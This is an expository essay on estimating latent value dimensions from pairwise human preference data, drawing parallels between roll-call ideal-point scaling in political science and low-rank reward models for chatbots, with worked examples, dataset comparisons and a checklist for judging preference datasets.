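# Recovering latent value dimensions from binary comparisons with the methods of roll-call scaling

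## Roll-call scaling and reward modeling as one statistical problem

Roll-call scaling is a family of statistical methods for estimating legislators' political positions from their votes. A roll call is a vote in which the clerk records each member's yes or no. Given enough roll calls, a political scientist can place every member on a map so that those who usually vote together are close and those who usually oppose each other are far apart. For the United States Congress, the main axis of that map runs from liberal to conservative, even when the researcher supplies no information about party or ideology.

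Reward modeling is used to train AI systems such as chatbots. Annotators, who may be paid raters or ordinary users, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores every response and gives higher scores to the ones people preferred. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

Roll-call scaling and reward modeling both use a long record of binary choices by many people to estimate something that nobody observes directly. Political scientists want to estimate legislators' positions, while developers have mostly wanted a single measure of response quality. But people disagree about what makes a response good, sometimes because they hold different values. Finding the lines along which they disagree is very similar to the political scientist's problem, and a short algebraic comparison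 shows how similar.

### Two tables of choices

Roll-call votes can be arranged in a table with a row for each legislator, a column for each roll call, and a 1 or a 0 for each vote cast. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) uses a table of 440 rows and 1,073 columns for the 106th House of Representatives (1999–2001), leaving out only the unanimous roll calls. The table holds 444,326 votes, so about 94% of its cells are full, with averages of roughly 1,000 votes per member and 414 per roll call.

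The corresponding table for a reward model has a row for each annotator and a column for each pair of responses, and it is nearly empty. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. Ten or more annotators judged the same prompt and responses in only about 2,582 cases. Each row also has fewer entries than in a roll-call table. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used 200 annotators from the English part of Community Alignment, each with at least fifty usable pairs, and the median annotator had only 225. They also used PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which provided about a tenth as many pairs per person.

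### The Bradley–Terry model and its single score

Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into probabilities of winning. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

Pr(A preferred to B) = F(r(A) − r(B)), where F(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

F is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

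To fit the model, the developer finds the scores that minimize the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), as *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sets out. This sum is large when rejected responses outscore chosen ones. The scores come from a neural network, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to build it. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its output layer with a "head" that converts the model's internal representation of a prompt and response (its embedding, a list of several thousand numbers) into one number. If the head is linear and the developer trains nothing else, fitting the model is logistic regression with the difference between the two embeddings as the predictors.

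The formula has no term for the person who made the choice. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and two groups of people, one of which prefers a reply that affirms the user's faith while the other prefers a secular one. If the groups are equal in size, the best-fitting scores for the two replies are equal, as they would be if every annotator had tossed a coin. If 70% prefer the secular reply, its score is about 0.85 points higher, and training pushes the chatbot toward it for everyone, including the 30% who prefer the other reply. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) state in *PAL* that the underlying assumption is that all users share one universal preference and any disagreement is noise.

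### The spatial model of a vote

Political scientists could not make that assumption, because they study disagreement among legislators. In their standard spatial account of voting, policies are points in a space with a small number of dimensions, d. Each legislator has an ideal point, the policy he or she likes best, and likes other policies less the farther they are from it. A roll call is a choice between two points, the policy that follows if the motion passes and the policy that follows if it fails.

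Clinton and colleagues turn this picture into a statistical model as follows. Write xᵢ for the ideal point of legislator i, ζⱼ for the Yea outcome of roll call j, and ψⱼ for the Nay outcome. Utility falls with the square of the distance, plus some random noise:

- utility of Yea = −‖xᵢ − ζⱼ‖² + noise
- utility of Nay = −‖xᵢ − ψⱼ‖² + noise

The legislator votes Yea when Yea has the higher utility, which happens when the difference between the two noise terms (Nay's minus Yea's) is smaller than

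‖xᵢ − ψⱼ‖² − ‖xᵢ − ζⱼ‖².

Now multiply out the squares. The first gives xᵢ'xᵢ − 2ψⱼ'xᵢ + ψⱼ'ψⱼ and the second gives xᵢ'xᵢ − 2ζⱼ'xᵢ + ζⱼ'ζⱼ, where the prime marks an inner product. The term xᵢ'xᵢ appears in both and cancels, which leaves

2(ζⱼ − ψⱼ)'xᵢ + ψⱼ'ψⱼ − ζⱼ'ζⱼ.

This expression is linear in the ideal point. All the curvature of the utility function has gone. Divide by σⱼ, the standard deviation of the difference in noise, and the result is

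P(yes) = F(βⱼ'xᵢ − αⱼ), with βⱼ = 2(ζⱼ − ψⱼ)/σⱼ and αⱼ = (ζⱼ'ζⱼ − ψⱼ'ψⱼ)/σⱼ.

If the noise is normal, F is the cumulative normal curve. If it follows the extreme-value distribution that economists favor, F is the logistic function, and the model is Bradley–Terry applied to one legislator at a time, with the negative squared distance as the score.

In a one-dimensional example with the Yea outcome at 0.6, the Nay outcome at −0.2, and σ = 1, β is 1.6 and α is 0.32. A legislator at 0.2, halfway between the outcomes, has β'x − α = 0 and is equally likely to vote Yea or Nay. With normal noise, a legislator at 0.7 votes Yea with probability 0.79, and one at −0.5 does so with probability 0.13.

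The discrimination vector β points from the Nay outcome toward the Yea outcome, and its length measures how sharply the vote separates members along that line. β is short when a motion would barely change policy or when members vote for idiosyncratic reasons. The item intercept α is the part of the result that is the same for everyone. For example, a motion that nearly all members support, whatever their ideology, has a β near zero and a large negative α.

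Educational testers already had this equation, which they call the two-parameter item response model. They use it for exams, where x is a student's ability, β is how well a question separates strong students from weak ones, and α is the question's difficulty. Testers usually care most about the questions, because they need to make one year's exam comparable with the next, while political scientists care about the people. Researchers in both fields observe nothing on the right-hand side of the equation. Clinton and colleagues stress that everything but the votes is unknown, including the positions of the bills.

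### From MacRae to the 106th House

The equation took decades to become usable. Poole, in *The Evolving Influence of Psychometrics in Political Science*, traces its parts to psychologists. Louis Thurstone built scales from pairwise comparisons, Louis Guttman ordered test items so that anyone who passes a hard one passes all the easier ones, and Clyde Coombs introduced the ideal point around 1950. Duncan MacRae applied such tools to Congress in 1958, factor-analyzing correlations between roll calls and between legislators and building separate scales for separate issues. MacRae also proposed the full spatial model, with an ideal point for each legislator and two outcomes for each vote, but computers of the time could not fit it. The scales ordered members but gave no distances between them. MacRae called this a "crucial gap" between the model and the data.

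Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, quote that passage on their first page and set out to close the gap. Their program, NOMINATE, which was published in a journal in 1985, combined the spatial model with the economists' random-utility model, in which each choice has a systematic part and a random part. Their utility curve is bell-shaped, while Clinton and colleagues' is quadratic. If every legislator always voted for the nearer outcome, a roll call would reveal only the midpoint between its two outcomes, and any pair of outcomes with the same midpoint would produce identical votes. Mistakes supply the missing information, because members make more of them near the midpoint than far from it. Poole and Rosenthal note that, "somewhat paradoxically", a researcher needs error to locate the outcomes. Bradley–Terry scores also depend on error, because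 the size of one response's lead over another can be estimated only from how often people choose the lower-scoring response.

Poole illustrates in *NOMINATE* what a probability model adds. Poole's earlier program, Edith, looked for the ordering of members that misclassified the fewest votes, and counted all errors alike. Rosenthal objected that Ted Kennedy voting with Jesse Helms is a bigger surprise than a moderate doing so. Whether a method treats such errors alike affects where it places mavericks. Edith ranked Dennis Kucinich, a Democrat who was strongly pro-labor and strongly against abortion, as the third most liberal of 438 members in the 105th House. NOMINATE put Kucinich on the center-left, at −0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1. Poole concedes that neither placement is quite satisfactory, since someone who is left on one issue and right on another has no good place on a single line.

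In *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes with an Empirical Application* (1996; journal version 1997), Heckman and Snyder assumed noise that makes the probability of a Yea vote linear in the legislator's position. Ordinary factor analysis can then do the estimation, which takes far less computation. They also found more dimensions in congressional voting than Poole and Rosenthal had. The disagreement is partly statistical, since the two sides made different assumptions about noise.

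Clinton, Jackman and Rivers published the Bayesian version in 2004. If the utilities were known, regression could recover the ideal points from the bill parameters, or the bill parameters from the ideal points. Their algorithm starts from arbitrary values and alternates between the two thousands of times, drawing random values at each step in proportion to how plausible they are. The draws show how uncertain each position is, along with anything computed from the positions. In the 106th Senate, for example, Susan Collins was the median member with probability 0.98, but ten senators each had more than a 5% chance of being the 33rd from the left, the one whose vote can decide whether a liberal president's veto stands.

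Their analysis of the 106th House shows the method working well. With one dimension, and so one number for each of 440 members, the model classified 89.9% of the individual votes correctly. Of the 1,073 roll calls, 1,007 separated members along that dimension to a statistically clear degree, and only two of the remaining 66 were closer than 60 to 40. The ideal points correlated at 0.996 with those from W-NOMINATE, a later version of Poole and Rosenthal's program. Some of the 89.9% is easy to achieve, because guessing the majority side is mostly right on lopsided votes. Some of it may also reflect party discipline rather than conviction. Clinton and colleagues warn that if leaders pressure their members and the model leaves this out, the estimated positions look more polarized than the true ones. Even so, the votes did not have to fit a single dimension this well.

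Researchers soon applied the methods outside legislatures. Carroll's (2023) bibliography in *Ideal Point Estimation* lists applications to courts, speeches, campaign donations and the accounts people follow on Twitter. In 2024, Chen and colleagues introduced the vocabulary to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, with PAL. They took the ideal point from Coombs, assigned one to each annotator, and scored a response by its distance from that point. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) presents PAL as a direct link between alignment and the older work in political science and psychometrics.

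### The low-rank reward model

Most later work on personal reward models uses a simpler form than PAL's, and it is the form closest to the roll-call equation. Write e(x,y) for the embedding of response y to prompt x. (In this literature x without a subscript is a prompt, while xᵢ in the roll-call literature is a person.) The reward of annotator u is

rᵤ(x,y) = e(x,y)'V wᵤ.

Each of the K columns of the matrix V defines a basis reward, a scoring rule that all annotators share. The K weights in wᵤ determine how much each basis reward counts for annotator u. "Low-rank" means that K is small. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, work with embeddings of 4,096 numbers and try values of K up to 20. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a basis reward might score. Bose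 and colleagues arrived at this form through collaborative ranking, which recommender systems use to predict a customer's tastes from those of other customers, without drawing on the study of legislatures.

Take a comparison between responses y₁ and y₂ and let Δ = e(x,y₁) − e(x,y₂) be the difference between their embeddings. Put the annotator's reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and the probability of choosing y₁ is

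F(Δ'V wᵤ) = F((V'Δ)'wᵤ).

The right-hand side is the roll-call equation with wᵤ in place of the ideal point, V'Δ in place of β, and no α. Suppose there are two basis rewards, conciseness and formality, and y₁ beats y₂ by 2 on conciseness and by 1 on formality, so that V'Δ = (2, 1). An annotator with weights (1, −0.5), who likes conciseness and dislikes formality, chooses y₁ with probability F(1.5), or 82%. An annotator with weights (−0.5, 1) is indifferent between the two responses.

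| Roll-call scaling | Low-rank reward modeling |
|---|---|
| Legislator i | Annotator u |
| Roll call j | Comparison of y₁ and y₂ for prompt x |
| Yea and Nay positions ζⱼ, ψⱼ | Embeddings e(x,y₁), e(x,y₂) |
| Ideal point xᵢ | Individual weights wᵤ |
| Discrimination vector βⱼ | V'Δ |
| Item intercept αⱼ | Usually none |
| P(yes) = F(βⱼ'xᵢ − αⱼ) | P(y₁ chosen) = F((V'Δ)'wᵤ) |

The table matches ideal points with weights, but the two work differently. A legislator with an ideal point can find a policy too far to the left or too far to the right, while an annotator whose weights reward conciseness always wants more of it in this model. Two-way votes do not reveal the difference. As Poole recounts, Herbert Weisberg showed in 1968 that on one dimension, and without error, voting for the nearer outcome and voting by a threshold produce the same pattern of Yeas and Nays. The models also share a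 weakness, because rotating or stretching the axes does not change any prediction if the discrimination vectors are adjusted to match.

### Where the correspondence fails

The most consequential difference is that a reward model can use the text of the responses. In roll-call scaling the positions of a bill are unknown, so each new roll call adds d + 1 parameters. The one-dimensional model of the 106th House therefore has 440 + 2 × 1,073 = 2,586 parameters. In the low-rank reward model the discrimination vector is computed from the text using V, so a new comparison adds no parameters. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and eight basis rewards, V has 32,768 entries. Reward modelers can therefore predict a choice between two responses that nobody has yet judged, whereas the basic roll-call model cannot predict votes on a bill until some members have voted on it. The disadvantage is that a reward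 model can pick up only the divisions that the embedding encodes, whatever the choice of V, while a roll-call model can pick up any division that shows in the votes, regardless of its cause.

The missing intercept matters less, but it causes problems later. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another answers that as of its last update it is Cyril Ramaphosa. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, as presumably most people would, whatever their values. In a roll-call model, such an item has a large α and a β near zero. The reward model has to produce the agreement from V'Δ and the weights. Eldagla and colleagues make the shared part explicit by splitting each annotator's weights into a population average w̄ and a personal deviation δᵤ, so that Δ'V w̄ is the same for everybody and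 acts as an intercept. But V'Δ still determines both the size of this shared part and how strongly the comparison divides people. The model can get closer to a separate intercept by using one basis reward on which every annotator has the same weight. The nearest counterpart of a one-dimensional roll-call model is therefore a reward model with two basis rewards, so dimension counts from the two fields are not directly comparable.

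Community Alignment also has far more empty cells than a roll-call matrix. A political scientist who knows the ideal points can estimate a roll call's β from its own column, which in the 106th House holds about 414 votes. A column in Community Alignment holds at most nine entries, except in the roughly 2,582 cases that ten or more people judged. Disagreement between two annotators can therefore seldom be observed directly. One usually has to infer it from their choices on different pairs, relying on the embedding to identify which pairs pose the same question. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this problem in the artificial dataset they built to test their method by having all sixty simulated annotators judge the same pool of responses. If they had written separate responses for each annotator, a single direction shared by everyone could have predicted all the choices by detecting whom a response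 was written for, and the data would have provided no evidence about individual differences.

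## Choosing comparison data that can reveal differences in values

A dataset can show how people's values differ only if it records who made each choice, includes several choices by each person, and provides some way to relate one person's choices to another's. A legislature's records have all three, because members vote by name, hundreds of times, on the same motions. Many preference datasets lack at least one. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators in HH, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, but the release does not show which annotator made each choice. HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, at first included only the mean score of five annotators, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). A later update added the individual ratings.

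### What anonymous choices hide

Take again the religious and secular replies to the user who is struggling with a loss. Suppose 1,000 anonymous people choose, and 500 pick each reply. At least three populations fit that result:

- Half the people always prefer the religious reply and half always prefer the secular one.
- Everyone is torn and leans one way or the other depending on the moment.
- Nobody has a preference, and people pick at random because the form demands an answer.

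A developer might personalize the chatbot for the first population, but has no reason to do so for the other two.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly what anonymous votes leave undetermined. A choice of the first reply scores +1 and a choice of the second scores −1. The average score over everyone is μ, the variance between people's own long-run averages is τ, and the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it is α. The data determine μ but allow any values of α and τ that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². With a 70–30 split, μ is 0.4. If α is zero, τ can be anywhere between 0, where everyone picks the first reply 70% of the time, and 0.84, where 70% of people always pick it and 30% never do. Collecting more anonymous votes does not narrow this range.

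Asking the same people twice shows whether a split reflects differences between people or inconsistent answers. Under a 70–30 split, two different people disagree 42% of the time. If everyone has the same 70% tendency, one person's two answers also disagree 42% of the time, but if everyone has a firm preference, they never do. The rate of disagreement between people minus the rate at which people contradict themselves is exactly τ/2. Including a "no preference" button makes it possible to measure α, which can be large. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 31% of those votes were ties.

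These results assume that a person's two answers are independent given that person's stable leaning. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, the population looks more divided than it is. Without repeated questions, though, a researcher can easily mistake inconsistency within a person for disagreement between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that typical annotators in PRISM, not just a few careless ones, score similar prompts inconsistently.

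Legislatures rarely hold the same vote twice, but a second vote on a related question provides similar information. Suppose the 1,000 people also choose between a religious and a secular wedding reading, and again split evenly. In the divided population, the 500 who chose the religious reply also choose the religious reading. If everyone is wavering, only about 250 of those 500 do. The totals are the same in both cases, so only the correlation between people's two answers distinguishes them. Roll-call scaling infers its dimensions from such correlations, as do low-rank reward models.

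Strong assumptions can partly make up for not knowing who made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when several groups each follow the Bradley–Terry model, their mixture generally does not, so the frequencies of anonymous choices over many pairs can contain some information about the groups. But *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes identifying such mixtures as subtle, and any groups recovered this way depend on the logistic curve being exactly right. Shirali and colleagues also prove that anonymous choices cannot reveal even the average of the groups' rewards. A second choice by the same person allows an approximate correction.

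### How many comparisons, and how to link them

Estimating an annotator's K weights requires at least K comparisons that differ in K independent ways, even if each comparison revealed the exact strength of the preference. *One for All* (2022) derives conditions of this kind for a model in which people have their own ideal points but share a measure of distance. Actual choices reveal much less than exact preference strengths. Suppose there is one known basis reward and the responses in every pair differ by 1 on it. For an annotator whose weight is near zero, the standard error of the estimated weight after n choices is about 2/√n, which is 0.46 after 19 choices, 0.24 after 67 and 0.06 after 1,000. Someone with a weight of 0.5 picks the higher-scoring response 62% of the time, and 19 choices cannot reliably distinguish that person from someone with a weight of zero.

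The comparisons also have to link annotators to one another. If 100 annotators judge one batch of pairs and another 100 judge a different batch, with no overlap, each batch yields its own map, and researchers can't compare positions across the two maps. Shared roll calls provide the link in Congress, while reward models mostly rely on the embedding. This works only if a taste carries over between topics, so that liking brevity in recipes is the same as liking it in condolences. Researchers can test whether it does on pairs that annotators judge in common.

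### Limits that more pairs do not remove

When people's values differ, their rewards for different responses are correlated. For example, people who like one religious reply tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the correlated probit, a model that includes such correlations. Each person's rewards for n responses are drawn from a multivariate normal distribution with a mean vector and a covariance matrix Σ, and the person picks the response with the highest reward. Anyone looking for dimensions of disagreement wants to estimate Σ, because those dimensions appear in it as groups of responses whose rewards rise and fall together.

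Pooled pairwise choices are not enough to recover the covariance matrix Σ. The researchers prove that for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and Σ give the same probability for every pair. In the simplest case, the means are equal and every pair splits 50–50 whatever Σ is.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses removes the ambiguity. Suppose two religious replies and one secular reply have the same mean reward. If the three rewards are independent and equally variable, each reply wins a third of the time. If people who like one religious reply nearly always like the other just as much, the secular reply wins about half the time and the religious replies split the rest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine the means and Σ, apart from an arbitrary origin and scale. Their proof requires normally distributed rewards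 that vary in every direction, and their estimation method also requires every ordering of every three responses to occur with some minimum probability. The number of choices the method requires grows with the square of the number of responses. It is therefore better suited to a fixed list, such as a sushi menu, than to chatbot data, in which nearly every response is new, unless features of the text replace individual responses.

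Recording who made each choice is another way around this limit. In one simulation with equal means and strong correlations, each method predicted a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. A probit model was right 50% of the time when fitted to pairs and 79% when fitted to best-of-three choices. Matrix completion, which learns from each user's ratings separately, was right 78% of the time. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, best-of-three training beat pairwise training by up to about five points, but it seldom beat a model with no correlations by more than one point. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue for three-way preferences when a dataset mixes groups without labeling them.

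The same choice probability can also arise from different reward differences. Xing writes the log-odds of choosing one response over another as c + aD, where D is the difference in reward that the annotator would find after careful thought, a is the attention that the pair receives, and c is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer reply. A 60–40 split has log-odds of about 0.4. With no default (c = 0), that could be a difference of 0.4 with a = 1, or a difference of 4 that most people miss, with a = 0.1. With a default of 1.4 and a = 1, it could be a difference of 1 in the opposite direction. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data perfectly.

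In the proof, attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair. If attention is constant and there are no defaults, Bradley–Terry scores match the rewards up to scale. When the responses are shown in random order, a habit of picking the first one favors neither response. Response times may help account for differences in attention, though some people are faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. It matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% of the data, but the response times in that test were simulated.

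Annotators' attention affects which value dimensions the comparisons reveal, because some values are easier to see than others. Annotators can notice religious wording at a glance, but may need ten minutes to check a false claim. Honesty could then look like a weak dimension even if they care about it more than religion. And if only some annotators check facts, estimated weights on honesty will differ between annotators whose values are the same.

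*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) represents disagreement more simply, by giving each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. If rewards are independent and normally distributed, response 1 beats response 2 with probability Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Doubling every r and s leaves these probabilities unchanged, so pairwise choices cannot reveal the absolute size of the disagreement.

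The remedy is to also ask whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar, using the same two bars for every response. If the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of people place a response above the low bar and 16% above the high bar, its mean reward r is 0 and its standard deviation s is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, r is still 0 but s is 2, so the response is more divisive. This method assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that the bars mean the same to everyone. In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. A judge's score does not measure how much people disagree about a response, so measuring human disagreement would require threshold labels from people. Even then, s would show that a response is divisive but not which value divides people.

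### What a Bradley–Terry fit means when its assumption fails

Fitting one Bradley–Terry score to a divided population produces a compromise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, of all the choice probabilities a single score could produce, the fit gives those closest to the true ones. Closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. The result assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, but nothing about how people choose. More data of the same kind only bring the fit closer to this compromise. Getting past it requires a richer model, such as one with individual weights, and the annotator identities to fit that model.

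The compromise can contradict the majority preferences. In an example from Xing, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%. Every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C, yet if the three pairs are equally common, the fitted score puts B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. No single score can reproduce all three percentages. Xing found a milder version of this pattern in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes, where the part of the log-odds that no single score can represent was 4.2%, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Those votes pool many people and prompts, so differences in taste could explain the pattern as easily as differences in attention.

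Because the fit depends on how often each pair of responses appears, the ranking can too. Shirali and colleagues imagine two equally large groups and three responses. One group's rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4, so response 2 has the highest average. Responses 1 and 2 appear equally often in the data. When response 3 makes up 2% of the sample, the fitted ranking puts response 2 above response 1. At 4%, the order reverses. The groups' rewards are the same in both cases, and even unlimited data would not fix the problem.

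### The agenda problem

In a legislature, leaders largely decide what comes to a vote. If they never allow a vote on abortion, the roll calls contain no direct evidence of members' views on it. In the spatial model, if the Yea and Nay outcomes never differ on a dimension, β is zero for that dimension, so a member's position on it can take any value without affecting the fit.

In preference data, the prompts and the models that write the responses determine which differences people can choose between, as the agenda does in roll-call voting. If the two responses never differ on a basis reward, that reward contributes zero to V'Δ, however many people choose and however strongly they feel. The problem is harder to notice when responses do differ on two basis rewards but the differences always occur together. Suppose an increase of 1 in secularity always comes with an increase of 2 in length.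 Then the data reveal only w₁ + 2w₂, where w₁ is the weight on secularity and w₂ the weight on length, so we can't tell whether someone likes secular replies or long ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested how fully chatbots' responses cover the range of human values. The polling company YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples, about 15,000 people in total, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, each with four responses: one balanced, two at opposite ends of a value dimension, and one ordinary response from the model Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One contrasts secular-rational with traditional values, and the other self-expression with survival, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security.

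People in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions, though most were near the middle. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the map, where only 41% of the people were. On average, a model's four responses to a prompt included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably help.

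The survey's responses were written to differ on these dimensions. The results therefore show that people differ when given such a choice, but not that these are the main ways their preferences about chatbots differ.

To test whether the narrow range matters for training, the researchers had GPT-4o label response pairs according to one value at a time, such as a preference for traditional replies. With ordinary responses, even the originals from PRISM's 21 models, fine-tuned models beat their starting versions on that value little more often than chance. When Llama instead wrote each set of four responses together, with instructions to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models won around 70–90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the coverage of traditional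 responses to 60% and of survival responses to 53%. The agenda still limits the results, because the set now depends on what Llama produces when asked for diverse values, and a value missing from its responses cannot appear as a dimension.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

The two public datasets best suited to this work differ in how the items to be compared were chosen. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited English-speaking crowdworkers, with census-matched samples for the United States and Britain, though the full group still leans white, Western and educated. Participants described their values in a survey and then held about six conversations with chatbots, writing all the prompts themselves: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two on something controversial. In the first turn, up to four models replied, and the participant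 rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-rated model then supplied two replies per turn for the rest of the conversation.

Researchers make pairs from PRISM by comparing one person's ratings of replies to the same prompt, so four ratings give up to six pairs. Pairs from later turns are less informative because both replies come from the same model and tend to be similar. Participants also chose their own topics, which is a bigger problem. Kirk and colleagues found, for example, that Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. An apparent difference in values may therefore reflect a difference in topics.

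Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators for Community Alignment in the same five countries as the YouGov survey, but separately from it. In each "comparison", an annotator chose the best of four responses. In the first turn, three of these came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was a default Llama response. The researchers wrote some of the prompts, and the annotators supplied the others. Annotators explained 44% of their choices.

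| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, from five countries |
| Opening prompts | Participants' own | Some set by researchers, some annotators' own |
| First-turn responses | Up to four, from 21 models | Three written to differ, one default |
| Judgment | Rating from 1 to 100 | Best of four |
| Median per person | 19 | 67 |
| Judged in common | One person per prompt | 2,582 prompts with at least ten people |
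| Not in English | 1% | 66% |

Community Alignment is the better source for value dimensions, mainly because its prompts are shared and its responses are more varied. Its best-of-four choices also contain information that pairs lack, but a researcher loses it by splitting each choice into three unlinked pairs. The three pairs record only one decision, so 67 choices do not provide 201 independent comparisons. PRISM is better for studying the subjects people bring up themselves and for relating their ratings to the values they say they hold.

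### A checklist for judging a dataset

1. Does every choice carry an annotator ID? Without one, the data support estimates of how the whole population splits and little else.
2. How many separate decisions did the median annotator make? Count a best-of-four choice once. With about 20 decisions, expect only a rough estimate even on a single dimension.
3. Did several people judge the same pairs? If not, every link between annotators depends on the embedding.
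4. Did anyone answer the same question twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the first answer?
5. Could annotators answer "no preference", and does the release include those answers?
6. How often do the two responses differ on the value of interest? Label a sample of pairs by hand, and check whether length or tone changes along with it.
7. Who chose the prompts? If annotators wrote their own, compare people within topics.
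8. Do some tasks offer three or more responses, or ask for a rating against a fixed standard?
9. Could a hurried reader notice the difference between the responses? Look for randomized order and recorded response times.

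## Choosing the shape of the utility function

A utility function turns the features of a response into a score for one annotator. The modeler must choose how the score changes with each feature, such as length or formality. In a linear reward, as in most low-rank reward models, more of a feature always raises the score or always lowers it, depending on the sign of the annotator's weight. An ideal-point reward, as in roll-call scaling, is highest at the annotator's preferred amount and falls on either side of it.

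### A best length

Suppose an annotator likes replies of about 200 words. Offered 100 words or 250, the annotator picks 250, which is closer to 200. Offered 250 or 500, the annotator picks 250 again. A positive weight on length wrongly predicts 500 in the second choice, and a negative weight wrongly predicts 100 in the first, so no weight on length reproduces both choices.

A quadratic utility can represent an annotator who prefers replies of about 200 words. If ℓ is length in hundreds of words, the utility is −(ℓ − 2)², which is −1 for a 100-word reply, −0.25 for a 250-word reply and −9 for a 500-word reply. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the annotator picks the 250-word reply over the 100-word one with probability 0.68, and over the 500-word one almost always.

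For a person with ideal length a, the score of a response of length ℓ is −(ℓ − a)², which expands to 2aℓ − ℓ² − a². The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The other two terms are a linear reward on length and squared length, with the same weight on squared length for everyone. A linear reward model can therefore represent a best length if the embedding contains something close to squared length. Embeddings aren't designed to include it, so a modeler who cares about a particular feature should add its square by hand.

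Adding the squared term also lets us test whether a linear reward is adequate. We fit one annotator's choices by logistic regression on the difference in length and the difference in squared length, with coefficients b₁ and b₂. If b₂ is negative, the annotator's preferred length is −b₁/(2b₂). If that falls outside the range of lengths in the data, a linear reward will do nearly as well. For example, if an annotator prefers 200 words but has only seen replies of 50 to 150, their choices will look like those of someone who always prefers longer replies.

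When each person makes only a few choices, a researcher can test the shape of the utility function across a group. Everyone chooses between 300 words and 100, and separately between 300 and 500. If rewards are linear in length and the two choices are independent, a person who picks 300 the first time with probability p picks it the second time with probability 1 − p, so at most a quarter of people should pick 300 twice. If rewards only rise or only fall with length, but not linearly, the limit is a half. A share above one half means that some people have an intermediate best length.

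### When an ideal point has a definite location

With quadratic utility, the comparison between two options is linear in the person's ideal point, as in the roll-call equation, and the options' positions set the intercept. If a is the person's ideal length in hundreds of words, the log-odds of choosing 250 words over 100 are 3a − 5.25, where 3 is twice the difference in length and 5.25 is the difference between the squared lengths. The odds are even at 175 words, the midpoint of the two options. For 250 against 500, the odds are even at 375 words. An annotator who picks 250 both times and makes no mistakes must have an ideal between 175 and 375 words.

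*The Geometry of Multidimensional Quadratic Utility* (Poole 2000) describes the same geometry in more dimensions. Each pair of options defines a plane through their midpoint, at right angles to the line joining them, and people prefer the option on their side of the plane. The planes cut the space into regions, and error-free choices place a person in one region. In two dimensions, 500 roll calls can produce up to 125,251 regions, so most of them are tiny.

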